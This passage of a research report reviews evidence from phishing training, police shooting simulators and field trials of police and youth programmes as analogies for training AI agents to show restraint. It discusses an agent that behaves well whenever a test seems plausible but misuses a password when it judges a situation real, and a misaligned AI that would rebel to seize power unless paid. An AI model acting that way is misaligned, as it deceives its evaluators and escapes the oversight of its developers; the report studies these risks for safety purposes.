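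| Subject of the email | Control group failed | Trained groups failed |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Trained employees fell for the login email only a third as often as untrained ones, but fell for the vacation email almost as often. Training generally helped less with more persuasive emails, although it also did not help with the weak password email. For the three most persuasive emails, it prevented at most about a tenth of the failures. A persuasive email differs from a large reward, but both make the wrong action more attractive. If training in restraint works the same way, tests with small temptations will overstate how well it works against large ones.

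Employees who passed one test also could not be relied on to pass the next. In the first month, 9.7% of employees failed, so testers who stopped then would have concluded that nine out of ten were safe. After eight months, 56% had failed at least once, and hundreds who had avoided seven emails fell for the eighth.

Part of the problem was that few employees studied the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, although finishing a page of plain text showed no such benefit. An AI agent can't close the training page, so we might expect its training to work better. But attention alone isn't always enough. All staff also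 had to complete an annual security course, and those who had taken it recently failed no less often than those who had taken it long before.

Other studies are more favourable. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations through a year of continuous training. According to Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025), employees were half as likely to fall for a phishing email by the end of this mandatory training. Steady, compulsory lessons may well work better than a page that people can ignore. But a fall in the failure rate over time is hard to interpret without an untrained group that receives the same emails. At UC San Diego Health, even the untrained control group failed almost 90% less often on the login email than on the vacation email.

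In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), as summarised by Ho and colleagues, phishing training led to small improvements, but so did emails that only warned people of consequences if they failed again. The training pages may therefore have helped mainly by reminding employees that phishing exists and that their employer was checking.

### Learning to expect a test

Employees in both large trials knew that their employer sometimes sent fake phishing emails, though not when. A child whose trainer has walked in on him also knows that a gun on a table may be part of a test. The results are harder to interpret because some of the people who passed may have done so because they thought it might be a test.

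That suspicion is useful for the children and employees themselves. A child who thinks any gun might be part of a test will leave real guns alone too, and an employee who suspects that every odd email is a test from the IT department won't click on a criminal's. Suspicion protects them as long as they can't tell real cases from staged ones. A replica gun looks real, and a simulated phishing email can be an exact copy of a real one.

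AI trainers could try to use the same effect by planting so many staged temptations that the agent can never be sure an opportunity is genuine. But this would fail if the agent could tell staged temptations from real ones, which may be easier when the stakes are high. Testers can easily fake a stored payment card, but it is much harder to convincingly fake a firm's entire cloud account, with years of messages and thousands of active customers. An agent might then behave well whenever a test is plausible and misuse the password in the one case that is too detailed to be fake. Experiments on evaluation awareness in language models address this possibility directly.

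None of the studies of people tested what happens when someone is confident that no tester could be involved. The longest follow-up in the gun-safety studies described here was eight weeks, and the children were still dealing with researchers or their parents. The participants were also calm and had time to think. Police officers often have to hold back when they are frightened and have less than a second to decide, and researchers can't safely stage such a situation without telling the officers. Researchers use simulators instead, so the officers know it is an exercise.

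## Simulator experiments on decisions under threat and surprise

In a use-of-force simulator, an officer faces a filmed or computer-generated scene and has a moment to decide whether to fire. For example, a man turns round and pulls a pistol or a phone from his jacket. In a role play, an actor or instructor plays the man. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review of eye-tracking studies, sorts the possible outcomes into four categories.

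| | Officer fires | Officer holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect is armed | Correct | Error that could cost the officer's life |
| Suspect is unarmed or surrendering | Error that could kill a harmless person | Correct |

Only the bottom row tests restraint, but researchers need both. An officer who never fired would make no mistakes in the bottom row.

Researchers add a threat of pain to these experiments because a film can't hurt anyone. In role plays, an instructor in protective clothing fires back with marking rounds, which are cartridges of coloured soap that sting when they hit. With filmed scenes, researchers can use a "shootback cannon" that fires small plastic bullets at the officer. Some laboratories threaten participants with electric shocks instead.

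### How threat changes aim and judgement

American officers hit the target with over 90% of their shots on ordinary shooting tests but with about half or fewer in real confrontations, according to figures cited in *Training with anxiety* (Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 2011). *Stress-Activity Mapping*, a study of officers on general duty, reports that shooting-range scores agree with other marksmanship tests but correspond poorly to performance in real shootings. Real confrontations also involve darkness and moving people, so fear may not explain the whole drop. Simulators let researchers change the threat while keeping everything else the same. A meta-analysis cited in *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* found that pressure lowered accuracy by 14.8% and slightly increased errors in the decision to fire.

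Those decision errors matter more for restraint than missed shots do. In *Shoot or don't shoot* (2011), Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans tested 36 officers with the shootback cannon on and with it off. With the cannon on, the officers more often shot suspects who were surrendering. They also aimed worse, and reacted faster when the suspect had a gun. Their gaze hardly changed, so they probably hadn't stopped looking at the right things. The researchers concluded that anxious officers acted more on their expectation of danger and less on what they saw.

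*Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* reports a similar pattern in the laboratory. Under threat of a shock, people responded faster and more accurately when an opponent drew a gun. They made more mistakes when he drew a phone, but only in the larger of the two studies. Threat therefore seems to make people readier to shoot rather than worse at everything, which helps against an attacker but endangers everyone else.

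### Practising against an opponent who fires back

If fear causes these errors, officers might make fewer of them after practising while afraid. Raôul Oudejans first tried this with 17 Dutch officers, in an experiment described in *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians. Officers who had trained for three one-hour sessions against an opponent who fired back no longer shot worse under fire, while those who had practised on cardboard targets still did.

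Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans then ran a somewhat larger trial with a follow-up. They randomly assigned 27 volunteer officers, with about 11 years of service on average, to two groups. In each test, the officers fired 40 rounds at a mannequin and 40 at an instructor who stood still and occasionally fired back. Between the first two tests, both groups did the same exercises in four weekly one-hour sessions, but 13 officers practised against an opponent who fired back, while the other 14 shot at a mannequin or cardboard. The table shows the percentage of rounds that hit the target.

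| Practice and test target | Before practice | Just after | Four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised under fire: mannequin | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Practised under fire: opponent firing back | 79% | 85% | 86% |
| Practised without threat: mannequin | 89% | 88% | 92% |
| Practised without threat: opponent firing back | 75% | 71% | 88% |

Being shot at initially lowered both groups' shooting accuracy by about 14 percentage points. After practice, it lowered accuracy by 6 points for the officers who had trained under fire and by 17 for the others. This is a large gain from only 48 practice rounds per officer, but the groups were small and the difference between them only just reached statistical significance.

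Four months later, the group that had practised without threat had caught up. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans suggest that these officers may have had enough practice during the first two tests, when they fired 80 rounds at an armed opponent. If so, the result supports the idea that people adapt quickly to being shot at. But it also means the follow-up had no comparison group without such practice, so we can't tell how much of the first group's accuracy came from the training sessions.

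In interviews, officers said they had at first rushed under fire and stopped concentrating on their aim, and that experience helped them focus on it again. The eye-tracking data fit this account, since officers who shot well tended to look at the target for longer before firing. However, the equipment gave full data for only eight officers just after the training, partly because so many closed their eyes or turned away when threatened.

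The threat was also fairly mild. Before training, the officers rated their anxiety at about 5 out of 10 under fire, compared with 2 facing the mannequin, and their heart rates were only about six beats a minute higher. More importantly, they never had to decide whether to fire, because their instructions were to shoot in every trial. The experiment shows that practice helps people who are afraid do what they already intend to do, but it doesn't test whether they hold back when they should.

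Practising while anxious also helps athletes. In *Training with anxiety has a positive effect on expert perceptual-motor performance*, 17 expert basketball players practised free throws for five weeks, and 17 expert darts players practised either high on a climbing wall, which made them anxious, or low on it. Only the players who had practised while anxious kept their accuracy when they were anxious later.

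Oudejans and his colleague Rob Pijpers also tested whether practice under mild pressure prepares people for stronger pressure, which is closer to what the safety proposal requires. Novices practised throwing darts while hanging low on a climbing wall, some of them mildly anxious and others not. Those who had practised with mild anxiety later threw equally well under low, mild and high anxiety, with the high-anxiety test held high up on the wall. The others threw worse when they were highly anxious. So practice can protect people against more pressure than they practised with. However, the throw was the same at any height, and participants had nothing to gain by missing.

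Low and colleagues pooled 14 studies of pressure training in 2021. Ten were from sport and four from law enforcement, according to *Performance Under Pressure in Sport*, a position statement by Exercise and Sports Science Australia. The average effect was *g* = 0.67, as reported in *Effects of psychological skills training on self-control, perceived physical self-defense capacity*, a trial with elite wrestlers. At that size, the average trained person would perform better than about 75% of untrained people. This effect is much larger than that of general self-control practice, perhaps because researchers tested people on the same skill they had practised. Most of the studies were from sport, however, so the average mainly reflects skilled performance and provides little evidence about decisions not to act.

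### Practising the decision

Practice can also improve the decision to fire. Martaindale (2021) randomly assigned 87 people to 20 minutes of practice at identifying weapons or to a control group. In a use-of-force scenario afterwards, the practice group made a third as many decision errors as the controls. In *The Consequences of Race for Police Officers' Responses to Criminal Suspects*, officers using a computer simulation at first mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white ones. This bias disappeared after extensive practice in which race did not predict who was armed. In both studies people learned which features of a scene to rely on, so the training addressed knowledge and attention more than fear.

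Errors caused by threat seem harder to remove. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans later tested whether practice would stop officers from shooting surrendering suspects when the cannon was on, and the errors remained (*Persistence of threat-induced errors in police officers' shooting decisions*, 2015). If this result holds generally, practice under threat restores officers' aim more easily than their restraint.

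*A Reasonable Officer*, a study of 122 working officers, also gives little reason to think that ordinary police training solves the problem. In a highly realistic scenario, 27.9% of the officers made an error in using lethal force. Force Science's summary for police trainers, *New Study Stress Training and the Objective Reasonableness Standard*, reports that officers with more training performed better overall but made more lethal-force errors. Each further level of training was associated with 37% higher odds of one type of error. However, the officers were not assigned to their training at random, and those who chose or were chosen for advanced tactical work may already have been quicker to use force.

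A smaller study, *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, found a much more hopeful result. Before a course of role plays with marking rounds, 7 of 24 participants fired on an unarmed person. Afterwards none did, and all 24 still fired on the armed attacker, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to shoot. But the study had no control group, and someone who has shot an unarmed person in one exercise has good reason to expect another in the next, so the participants may have learned how trainers design exercises as well as how to judge a threat.

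Other researchers have tried to train the parts of the response separately. Judith Andersen's group teaches officers to regulate their bodies' stress response, partly by showing them measurements of their own heartbeat. This may help, since the review *Complex Motor Learning and Police Training* reports that officers who regulate stress better make fewer shooting errors. Andersen's earlier findings suggested that officers would need retraining every year to keep their gains. Her group has also tested a one-day course in a controlled trial, which Di Nota, Arpaia and colleagues (2021) describe in *Testing the Efficacy of a 1-Day Police Decision-Making and Autonomic Modulation Intervention*. They say one urgent question for researchers is how long training must last for skills to transfer to police work.

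Practice at stopping an action has produced mixed results in simulated shooting, as it did with children. *Response Inhibition and Shooting Performance Under Threat*, a master's thesis, describes an experiment in which a fairly short course of stopping exercises reduced the number of civilians people shot in a simulation. But the simulation involved no threat, and the researchers didn't measure whether people had become better at stopping, so something else in the exercises may have helped. *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?* reports a later randomised trial of a different exercise, in which people looked for a weapon among five pictures while ignoring a distracting one. The researchers had designed this exercise specifically for shooting decisions, but the trial found only limited evidence of transfer.

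### Emergencies that pilots expect

Police trainers add threat to make exercises realistic, but an exercise can still be unrealistic if trainees know what is coming. Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a 2025 study of trainee pilots, credits training with much of the fall in fatal accidents, from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years, though better aircraft must account for some of it too. Yet trained crews sometimes do the opposite of what they have rehearsed. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots learn to respond by lowering the nose. In 2009 the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 pulled the nose up during an unexpected stall, overriding the automatic safety system, and the plane crashed near Buffalo, New York.

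Casner and colleagues (2013) compared how 18 airline pilots handled a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off when they expected the emergency and when it surprised them. When surprised, the pilots took longer to respond and followed the correct procedures less well, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. They already knew the procedures, but in familiar drills they had a cue for which one to use, like the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiment.

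Landman and colleagues (2018) had two groups of airline pilots practise control problems in a simulator, one in varied, unpredictable scenarios and the other in predictable ones. The first group coped better with a later surprise. This result agrees with the advantage of mixed practice in mathematics and timing, and strengthens the case for hiding an AI agent's staged temptations among ordinary tasks.

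Even a good simulator can't fully surprise anyone who has come to be tested. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) describes scenarios meant to startle pilots with sudden or loud events, or surprise them with rare and puzzling ones. The researchers included more surprise scenarios than startle scenarios because they expected to have trouble surprising enough of the pilots. Airline pilots may fly for years without an engine failure, so a real emergency probably surprises them more than anything researchers can produce in a simulator.

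### Consequences missing from the simulator

Marking rounds weakly reproduce an officer's fear of being shot, but not his fears of killing an innocent person, standing trial or losing his job, which make him more reluctant to fire. A study of police cadets that is also called *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* used live ammunition, which made the cadets more cautious than training weapons usually do. It also cites research on Norwegian officers in real confrontations, who tended to hold their fire until a threat had become an actual attack. Officers facing the plastic bullets instead fired too readily. We therefore can't assume that errors at high stakes will be larger versions of the errors in a simulator.

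Restraint is also much riskier outside training. In an experiment cited in the cadet study, suspects with a gun pointed at the ground needed an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire. Officers who were already aiming at them needed 380 milliseconds to fire back. An officer who waits to be certain may therefore be shot first, whereas in an exercise the same decision leaves him with a bruise. The sandbox agent likewise loses only a few points when it leaves the payment card alone.

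Practicing under mild pressure is still worthwhile for people who want to do the right thing but might fail out of fear or haste. Researchers have to study officers on the job after such training to find out whether it changes what they do when their lives and careers are at risk, as researchers did after a decision-making course in Chicago.

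## Field trials of police and violence-prevention training

Police officers have to report when they use force, from twisting a wrist to shooting someone, and their departments record every arrest. If a department gives a course to a randomly chosen group of officers, researchers can later compare their records with those of the other officers. Officers write many of these records themselves, which is a weakness, but the records cover real encounters with real stakes.

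Officers can use less force without showing more restraint. One who stays in his car all night uses none, and force is sometimes necessary, for example to drag an attacker off a victim. A fall in force is therefore an improvement only if officers do as much police work as before and nobody is harmed as a result.

### The Chicago course

In *A Cognitive View of Policing*, Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023) argue that many bad decisions in policing come from jumping to conclusions under stress. For example, an officer in a dark alley might see something glint in a shouting man's hand, take it for a gun and fire without considering that it might be a phone. They designed a course called Situational Decision-Making, which teaches officers to look for a second explanation before they act on the first.

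The course has four four-hour sessions, usually several weeks apart, with about 16 officers and four trainers. The first two sessions include more classroom teaching. Officers discuss times when civilians showed "contempt of cop", for example by talking back or refusing to show identification, and notice how easily this angers them. They practise breathing exercises while listening to chaotic radio calls. They also learn to recognise seven "thinking traps", such as catastrophising (assuming the worst) and personalisation (assuming that someone is trying to provoke you). To separate facts from impressions, they describe a scene as a camera would record it, so they might say that a man put his hand in his pocket but not that he was disrespectful.

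Officers also watch videos of ambiguous situations, write down their explanations privately and then compare them. In one video, a man holding a bottle near a dumpster shouts threats, apparently at somebody out of view. The man it was based on had schizophrenia and wasn't threatening anyone.

The last two sessions are all scenarios. Over the whole course, officers go through about 12 simulator exercises, about 60% of which turn out to be threatening. After each one, the trainers ask what the officer thought was happening, what the evidence was and what else could have explained it. Chicago's recruits already used simulators, so these discussions were the new part. Officers also begin the later sessions by describing how they have used the course on duty. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Situational Decision-Making (Sit-D)* explains that the developers spread the sessions over months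 so that officers would remember more, whereas most police courses take a day or two.

In the trial, Dube and colleagues randomly assigned 1,059 of 2,070 officers to the course. The other 1,011 took other police training, as an active control group. Of the officers assigned to the course, 913 completed the first two sessions and at least one later one. The analysis includes everyone assigned to the course, whether or not they attended, so the results can't look better just because the most motivated officers attended.

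### Tests at the academy

About four months after the course, 1,696 of the officers took several tests. In one, they watched a driver jump out of his car at a police stop and run to the rear door. Small details showed that he had stopped near a hospital. About 64% of trained officers suggested that he might need help, compared with 58% of untrained officers. In another test, trained officers remembered more details that contradicted their own conclusion about a photograph. Trained officers also lowered their estimate of the threat more than untrained officers did when a gunman in a video dropped his weapon and raised his hands. These differences were real but small, mostly less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

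Other results were less encouraging. Although about 76% of trained officers knew what personalisation meant, compared with 34% of untrained officers, the training didn't change how they interpreted recordings of civilians swearing at officers or refusing to show identification. Trained and untrained officers were equally inclined to think the civilians were trying to antagonise the officer. Dube and colleagues suspect that the recordings gave too little context for officers to think of other explanations. The officers may also have learned the term without forming the habit of applying it.

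In the simulator, trained officers talked more to people and were roughly five percentage points more likely to shoot someone who posed a direct, deadly threat. They were no less likely to shoot people who didn't. The comparison is rough because the second group included a man holding a gun to his wife's head, whom some officers may have been right to shoot. Still, there was no evidence in this test that the course made officers hold their fire more often.

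### Force and arrests on the street

The main results cover the four months after training. Dube and colleagues focus on two bad outcomes they had specified beforehand: non-lethal force and "discretionary" arrests, which are for charges such as disorderly conduct or obstructing an officer. Officers often make these arrests out of irritation, when they could have settled the matter another way. Of everything the trial measured, these arrests come closest to a temptation, because an angry officer can use one to end an argument.

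| Per 1,000 officers per month | Untrained | Trained | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force | 38.1 | 29.2 | −23% | −47% to 0% |
| Discretionary arrests | 36.8 | 28.4 | −23% | −46% to 0% |
| All arrests of Black people | 2,017 | 1,795 | −11% | −21% to −1% |
| Days off because of injury | 1,179 | 607 | −49% | −78% to −19% |

The two main results are imprecise. Based on the intervals, which were calculated from the paper's standard errors, the true reduction could be almost nothing or almost half. The *p*-values were 0.051 for force and 0.048 for arrests, and both rise to between 0.07 and 0.10 without adjustments for officers' experience and earlier records. But the two results support each other, and they are largely separate evidence because about 80% of uses of force occurred in months when the officer made no discretionary arrests.

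The fall in arrests of Black people is a surprising case of transfer, because the course included little about race and arrests of other people hardly changed. Officers may have been jumping to conclusions more often about Black people, so a general habit of reconsidering made more difference to their arrests.

Overall activity, measured by an index of a dozen items from parking tickets to recovered guns, was nearly the same for trained officers and the comparison group. But an index can stay level while its parts change, and arrests not classed as discretionary fell by 9%, a result of borderline statistical significance. Trained officers may therefore have become more reluctant to make arrests in general, as the children who practised stopping became slower to do anything.

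The drop in injuries is the clearest result statistically, although Dube and colleagues had not planned to analyse it. If it is real, restraint made the officers safer, which would help explain why they kept to it. Trained officers may simply have reported less of the force they used, however. Complaints against officers might have revealed this, and Dube and colleagues originally planned to make them a main outcome. The number of complaints did not differ significantly between the groups, but a complaint takes five months on average to reach the database, so many were missing. Dube and colleagues therefore moved these results to an appendix.

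Dube and colleagues followed the records for a year. The next table shows the difference between trained and untrained officers, again per 1,000 officers per month.

| | Months 1–4 | Months 5–8 | Months 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force | −9.0 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| Discretionary arrests | −8.4 | −9.2 | +0.5 |
| Days off because of injury | −578 | −102 | +331 |

The effect on injuries clearly faded. The effects on force and arrests probably did too, but chance could explain the differences between the periods, so the timing is unclear. Over the whole year, trained officers made 18% fewer discretionary arrests, a statistically significant difference. They also used force 12% less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. Dube and colleagues recommend refresher courses. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a task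 force in Ohio has since recommended the course statewide.

### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

The Chicago course may have been more useful than its standardized effect size suggests. Untrained officers each used non-lethal force about 0.038 times a month, and trained officers used it 0.0089 times less, a reduction of nearly a quarter. For rare events that happen independently, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, here about 0.195. The effect size is therefore *d* = 0.0089 / 0.195, or about 0.05, which is smaller than even the corrected average effects of squeezing handgrips and avoiding sweets.

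Rare outcomes are also hard to study, and the most important outcome was the rarest. In the year after training, the 2,070 officers were involved in only 20 incidents of lethal force, a category that includes shootings and choke-holds. Suppose that without any effect each group would have had 10, and that the course prevented 23% of them, as it may have done for lesser force. The trained group would then be expected to have 7.7. But chance alone makes such counts vary, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of

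√(10 + 7.7) ≈ 4.2

The expected difference of 2.3 is only about half of this. Researchers usually require about two standard deviations before they call a result significant, so they would have missed this effect more than nine times out of ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need an expected difference of about 2.8 standard deviations. If *n* is the number of incidents expected in the untrained group, then

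0.23 × *n* = 2.8 × √(1.77 × *n*), which gives *n* ≈ 262

That is 26 times as many incidents as the trial had. Researchers would have to follow about 54,000 officers for a year, roughly five times the size of the Chicago Police Department. With 2,070 officers, they could reliably detect an effect only if the course prevented about nine in ten lethal incidents.

The paper's tables give results for non-lethal force and for all force together, so subtracting one from the other leaves the lethal incidents. In the first four months, this comes to about one incident among untrained officers and about seven among trained ones. With numbers this small, such a gap can arise by chance, and the seven may come from fewer encounters because every officer involved in an incident counts separately. The figures therefore don't establish that the course caused shootings, and they certainly don't support a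 claim that it reduced lethal force. Including lethal incidents shrinks the overall fall in force from 23% to 19%, which is no longer close to significant (*p* = 0.108).

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that never fails a test. If an agent misuses a password with probability *p* each time it finds one, the chance that it behaves well in all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 1,000 tests without a failure, testers can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, even if real occasions resemble the tests. At that rate, an agent used by thousands of firms could cause several disasters.

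### Training a whole force in turn

Police chiefs may not want to leave half their officers untrained. A stepped-wedge trial avoids this by training everyone, but at different times. In a simple version with three groups, the timetable looks like this:

| Group | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| B | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained |
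| C | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained |

The boundary between untrained and trained months runs down the table in steps, which gives the design its name. Researchers can compare group A with the other two groups in February, and group C with the other two in March. A quiet spring would reduce force in all three groups at once. If researchers only compared each group before and after the course, they might mistake that drop for a benefit of training. The design's weakness is that no untrained group remains by April, so researchers can't easily tell how long the effects last.

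*The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police* (Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues, 2024) used this design with 1,843 frontline officers of Avon and Somerset Police in south-west England. Each week for a year, about 35 of them took a new two-day course. The old courses relied on repetitive drills in physical techniques, while in the new one officers acted out five common situations: custody, a domestic incident, a street fight, a stop and search, and an encounter with a vulnerable person.

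Officers took turns as the police officer, the member of the public and an observer. They repeated each scene several times, and the member of the public resisted to a different degree each time, from full cooperation to a serious attack. Officers could pause a scene or go back and try something else. Trainers taught a technique separately only when someone was struggling with it. Because the resistance kept changing, officers had to judge how much force, if any, each version of a street fight called for instead of learning a single correct response, much as students with mixed mathematics problems had to choose a formula.

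In an average week, 11.2% of untrained officers used force, which in England includes handcuffing someone who cooperates. The course reduced this share by 8.0% to 10.9%, depending on how Sanders and colleagues adjusted for the time of year. The smaller estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 13%. Most of the reduction was in physical force, such as restraining people on the ground. The share of officers involved in an incident that injured a member of the public fell by about a third, and injuries to officers did not rise. The effect is smaller than in Chicago but more certain, because the kinds of force counted in England are much more common and the study had 100 weeks of records for each officer.

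The force trained each officer when their previous training was due to expire, rather than at random. This is almost as good as random assignment, since the expiry date has little to do with how an officer behaves, and the analysis compares each officer with their own earlier record. But the weeks after the new course were probably closer, on average, to an officer's latest training than the weeks before it were. Some of the benefit could therefore come from taking any refresher recently, whether the old course or the new one. As in Chicago, the evaluators included people from the organisation that developed the course, here the College of Policing.

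Every officer had taken the course by the end of the year, so the trial provides little evidence on whether the training's effects fade. The College of Policing's *Public and personal safety training (PPST)* describes a project meant to examine how results change with time since training, but it is not due to finish until 2029.

Robin Engel and colleagues ran an earlier stepped-wedge trial in Louisville, Kentucky, of a course in de-escalation, which means calming a confrontation through talk, patience and distance. *Does De-escalation Training Work?*, a 2020 systematic review by Engel, McManus and Herold, found 64 evaluations of such courses. Most were of courses for nurses and psychiatric staff, and the designs were generally weak. At that point, no study had shown that de-escalation training reduced police use of force in the field.

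In Louisville, uses of force fell by 28% after the training. According to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, injuries to citizens fell by about 26%, and Sanders and colleagues report that injuries to officers also fell. These are large effects, but the researchers had only nine patrol divisions, which they sorted into three groups. A change of commander or a local feud in one part of the city could look like an effect of the training if it happened around the same time. This is much less likely to distort the results of a trial with 52 weekly groups. The Louisville data also run to the end of April 2020, so they include the first weeks of the pandemic.

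### Better answers and the same conduct

McLean, Wolfe and colleagues (2020) tested another police course in *Randomized controlled trial of social interaction police training*. When asked about an imaginary encounter with a citizen, trained officers gave higher priority to communicating fairly than untrained officers did. But the researchers found no evidence in official reports from before and after the training that officers' use of force had changed.

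The officers may have learned which answer the trainers wanted, or they may have sincerely changed their priorities but fallen back on old habits when someone shouted at them. The course might also have had an effect too small to detect. The Chicago trial barely detected a 23% fall with more than 2,000 officers, so unless a study is very large, finding no change in force reports is weak evidence that the training had no effect.

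Officers in Chicago would have found it harder to give the expected answers, because Dube and colleagues tested what they noticed and remembered, and there is no obvious right number of details to recall from a photograph. The test results also agreed with the field records. But the test gains were tiny and the change in use of force was fairly large, so even there the scores would have been a poor guide to the size of the effect.

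### Fights, arrests and robberies

Two programmes for young men suggest that similar training can affect serious violence. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (2017), Sara Heller, Anuj Shah (who later helped design the police course) and colleagues tested Becoming a Man, a school programme for boys in poor Chicago neighbourhoods. In one exercise, a boy has 30 seconds to get a ball from another boy. Most try to take it by force. The group leader then asks why nobody asked for the ball, and the boys usually admit that it hadn't occurred to them or that they expected a refusal. They learn that a first reading of a situation may be wrong just after they have acted on their own.

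In two randomised trials with nearly 5,000 boys, taking part reduced arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50% during the programme. In the first trial, which had later data, more of the boys finished school, but the effect on arrests faded after the programme ended. Heller and colleagues found no sign that the boys had gained self-control or "grit". The programme seemed instead to help them slow down and consider whether their automatic response suited the situation. This fits the poor results of general self-control drills, which asked people to override impulses without teaching them to reconsider anything.

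The men in the other programme had more to gain by breaking the law. For *Reducing Crime and Violence* (2017), Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan recruited 999 men in Monrovia, Liberia, many of whom lived by theft, drug dealing or other crime. They randomly assigned the men to be offered eight weeks of group cognitive behavioural therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. In therapy, the men practised controlling their anger, planning ahead and behaving like ordinary members of society. For homework, they might go into a bank or a shop, where they would normally expect to be turned away.

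Therapy alone and cash alone each reduced crime and violence at first, but these effects had largely faded after a year. The reduction remained large among men who had received therapy and then cash. Ten years after the programme, these men were still committing about half as many thefts and robberies as men who had received neither. These results rely on the men's own reports, and some may have hidden their crimes, but few studies of any kind of training have found a benefit after ten years.

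The grant can't have replaced the income from crime for long, because the men's earnings were soon no higher than before. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the grant let the men practise their new way of life for a few more months. On this account, the course started the change, and it lasted because the men kept practising in real life.

### What the successful programmes share

No single feature, including subject matter, separates the programmes that changed conduct from those that didn't. McLean's course taught fair communication and had no visible effect on force, but Dube and colleagues cite substantial evidence that other courses in treating the public fairly do work. They also report that training officers about unconscious racial bias appears ineffective. Their own course barely discussed race but reduced arrests of Black people, perhaps because it gave officers something to do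 when they had to make a decision.

Practice with feedback is a more promising explanation. The courses in Chicago and England had people act and then discuss what they had done, as did Becoming a Man and the Liberian therapy. But none of these trials compared versions with and without this practice, and the programmes differed in many other ways, including length and teachers.

Supervision may have some of the same effects as training. Dube and colleagues describe an experiment by Owens and others (2018) in which supervisors talked with officers about how they had made decisions in recent encounters. Six weeks later, those officers were significantly less likely to make arrests. Like correcting children on the spot, these conversations dealt with something the person had done. Like the battlefield ethics course, they may also have worked by showing that a superior was paying attention.

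Dube and colleagues cite research showing that changes in department policy can alter how much force officers use, even without a new course. This makes it harder to judge training by comparing a department before and after it, because departments that introduce a course after a scandal often rewrite their rules at the same time. Rule changes can't explain the Chicago result, since trained and untrained officers worked the same shifts in the same units under the same rules. But those rules may have helped the course to work. Chicago's police were under a court-supervised reform agreement, and officers who held back from using force could expect their superiors to approve.

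In most of these programmes, people also gave up little by showing restraint. Officers who avoided a struggle may have spared themselves an injury, and boys who avoided a fight stayed out of trouble. The Liberian men are the main exception, because obeying the law meant giving up income, and therapy alone didn't produce a large and lasting change in them. But even they were choosing whether to commit familiar crimes for familiar sums. Researchers can't find out how far a trained man's restraint extends by offering him larger and larger real opportunities until he gives in. But they can train a language model on small temptations in a simulated setting and then test it on much larger ones.

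## Experiments that train language models at low stakes and test them at high stakes

Developers can't safely train an AI agent on real opportunities to seize power, so it can only learn about them from smaller, safer opportunities. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill point out in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that every method of making AI safe has this problem.

Researchers can measure part of the gap with language models, because they can train a model on choices about a few dollars and then ask it about sums larger than the world economy. The most direct experiments test a model's attitude to risk, which is only one component of restraint.

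### Paying an agent not to rebel

Thornley and MacAskill consider what to do if training fails and an AI turns out misaligned, pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Their example is an AI that wants to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. The developers could give it something to lose by paying it a wage to spend more or less as it likes.

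If an AI cares only about the average amount of resources it can expect, and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the whole universe, it would reject any offer of less than half the universe to not rebel. Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Such an AI would prefer a modest sum it will probably get to an enormous one it may well not get.

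They suggest aiming for a utility function, a formula for how much the agent values each level of wealth *w* in dollars:

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

The agent chooses the option with the highest average utility. Suppose it has nothing and can take either $40 for certain or a coin flip for $100:

- $40 for certain: *u*(40) = 1 − *e*^(−0.4) ≈ 0.330
- Coin flip: 0.5 × *u*(100) + 0.5 × *u*(0) = 0.5 × 0.632 + 0 ≈ 0.316

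The agent takes the $40, even though the coin flip pays $50 on average. But if the certain sum were only $10, its utility would be 0.095, and the agent would flip the coin.

Utility can never exceed 1, and it already reaches 0.99995 at $1,000, so this agent values the universe hardly more than $1,000. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success therefore has a utility of about 0.5. Even if the agent thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it, it will cooperate if 0.51 × *u*(payment) is more than 0.5. Thornley and MacAskill put the required payment at about $394, equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day.

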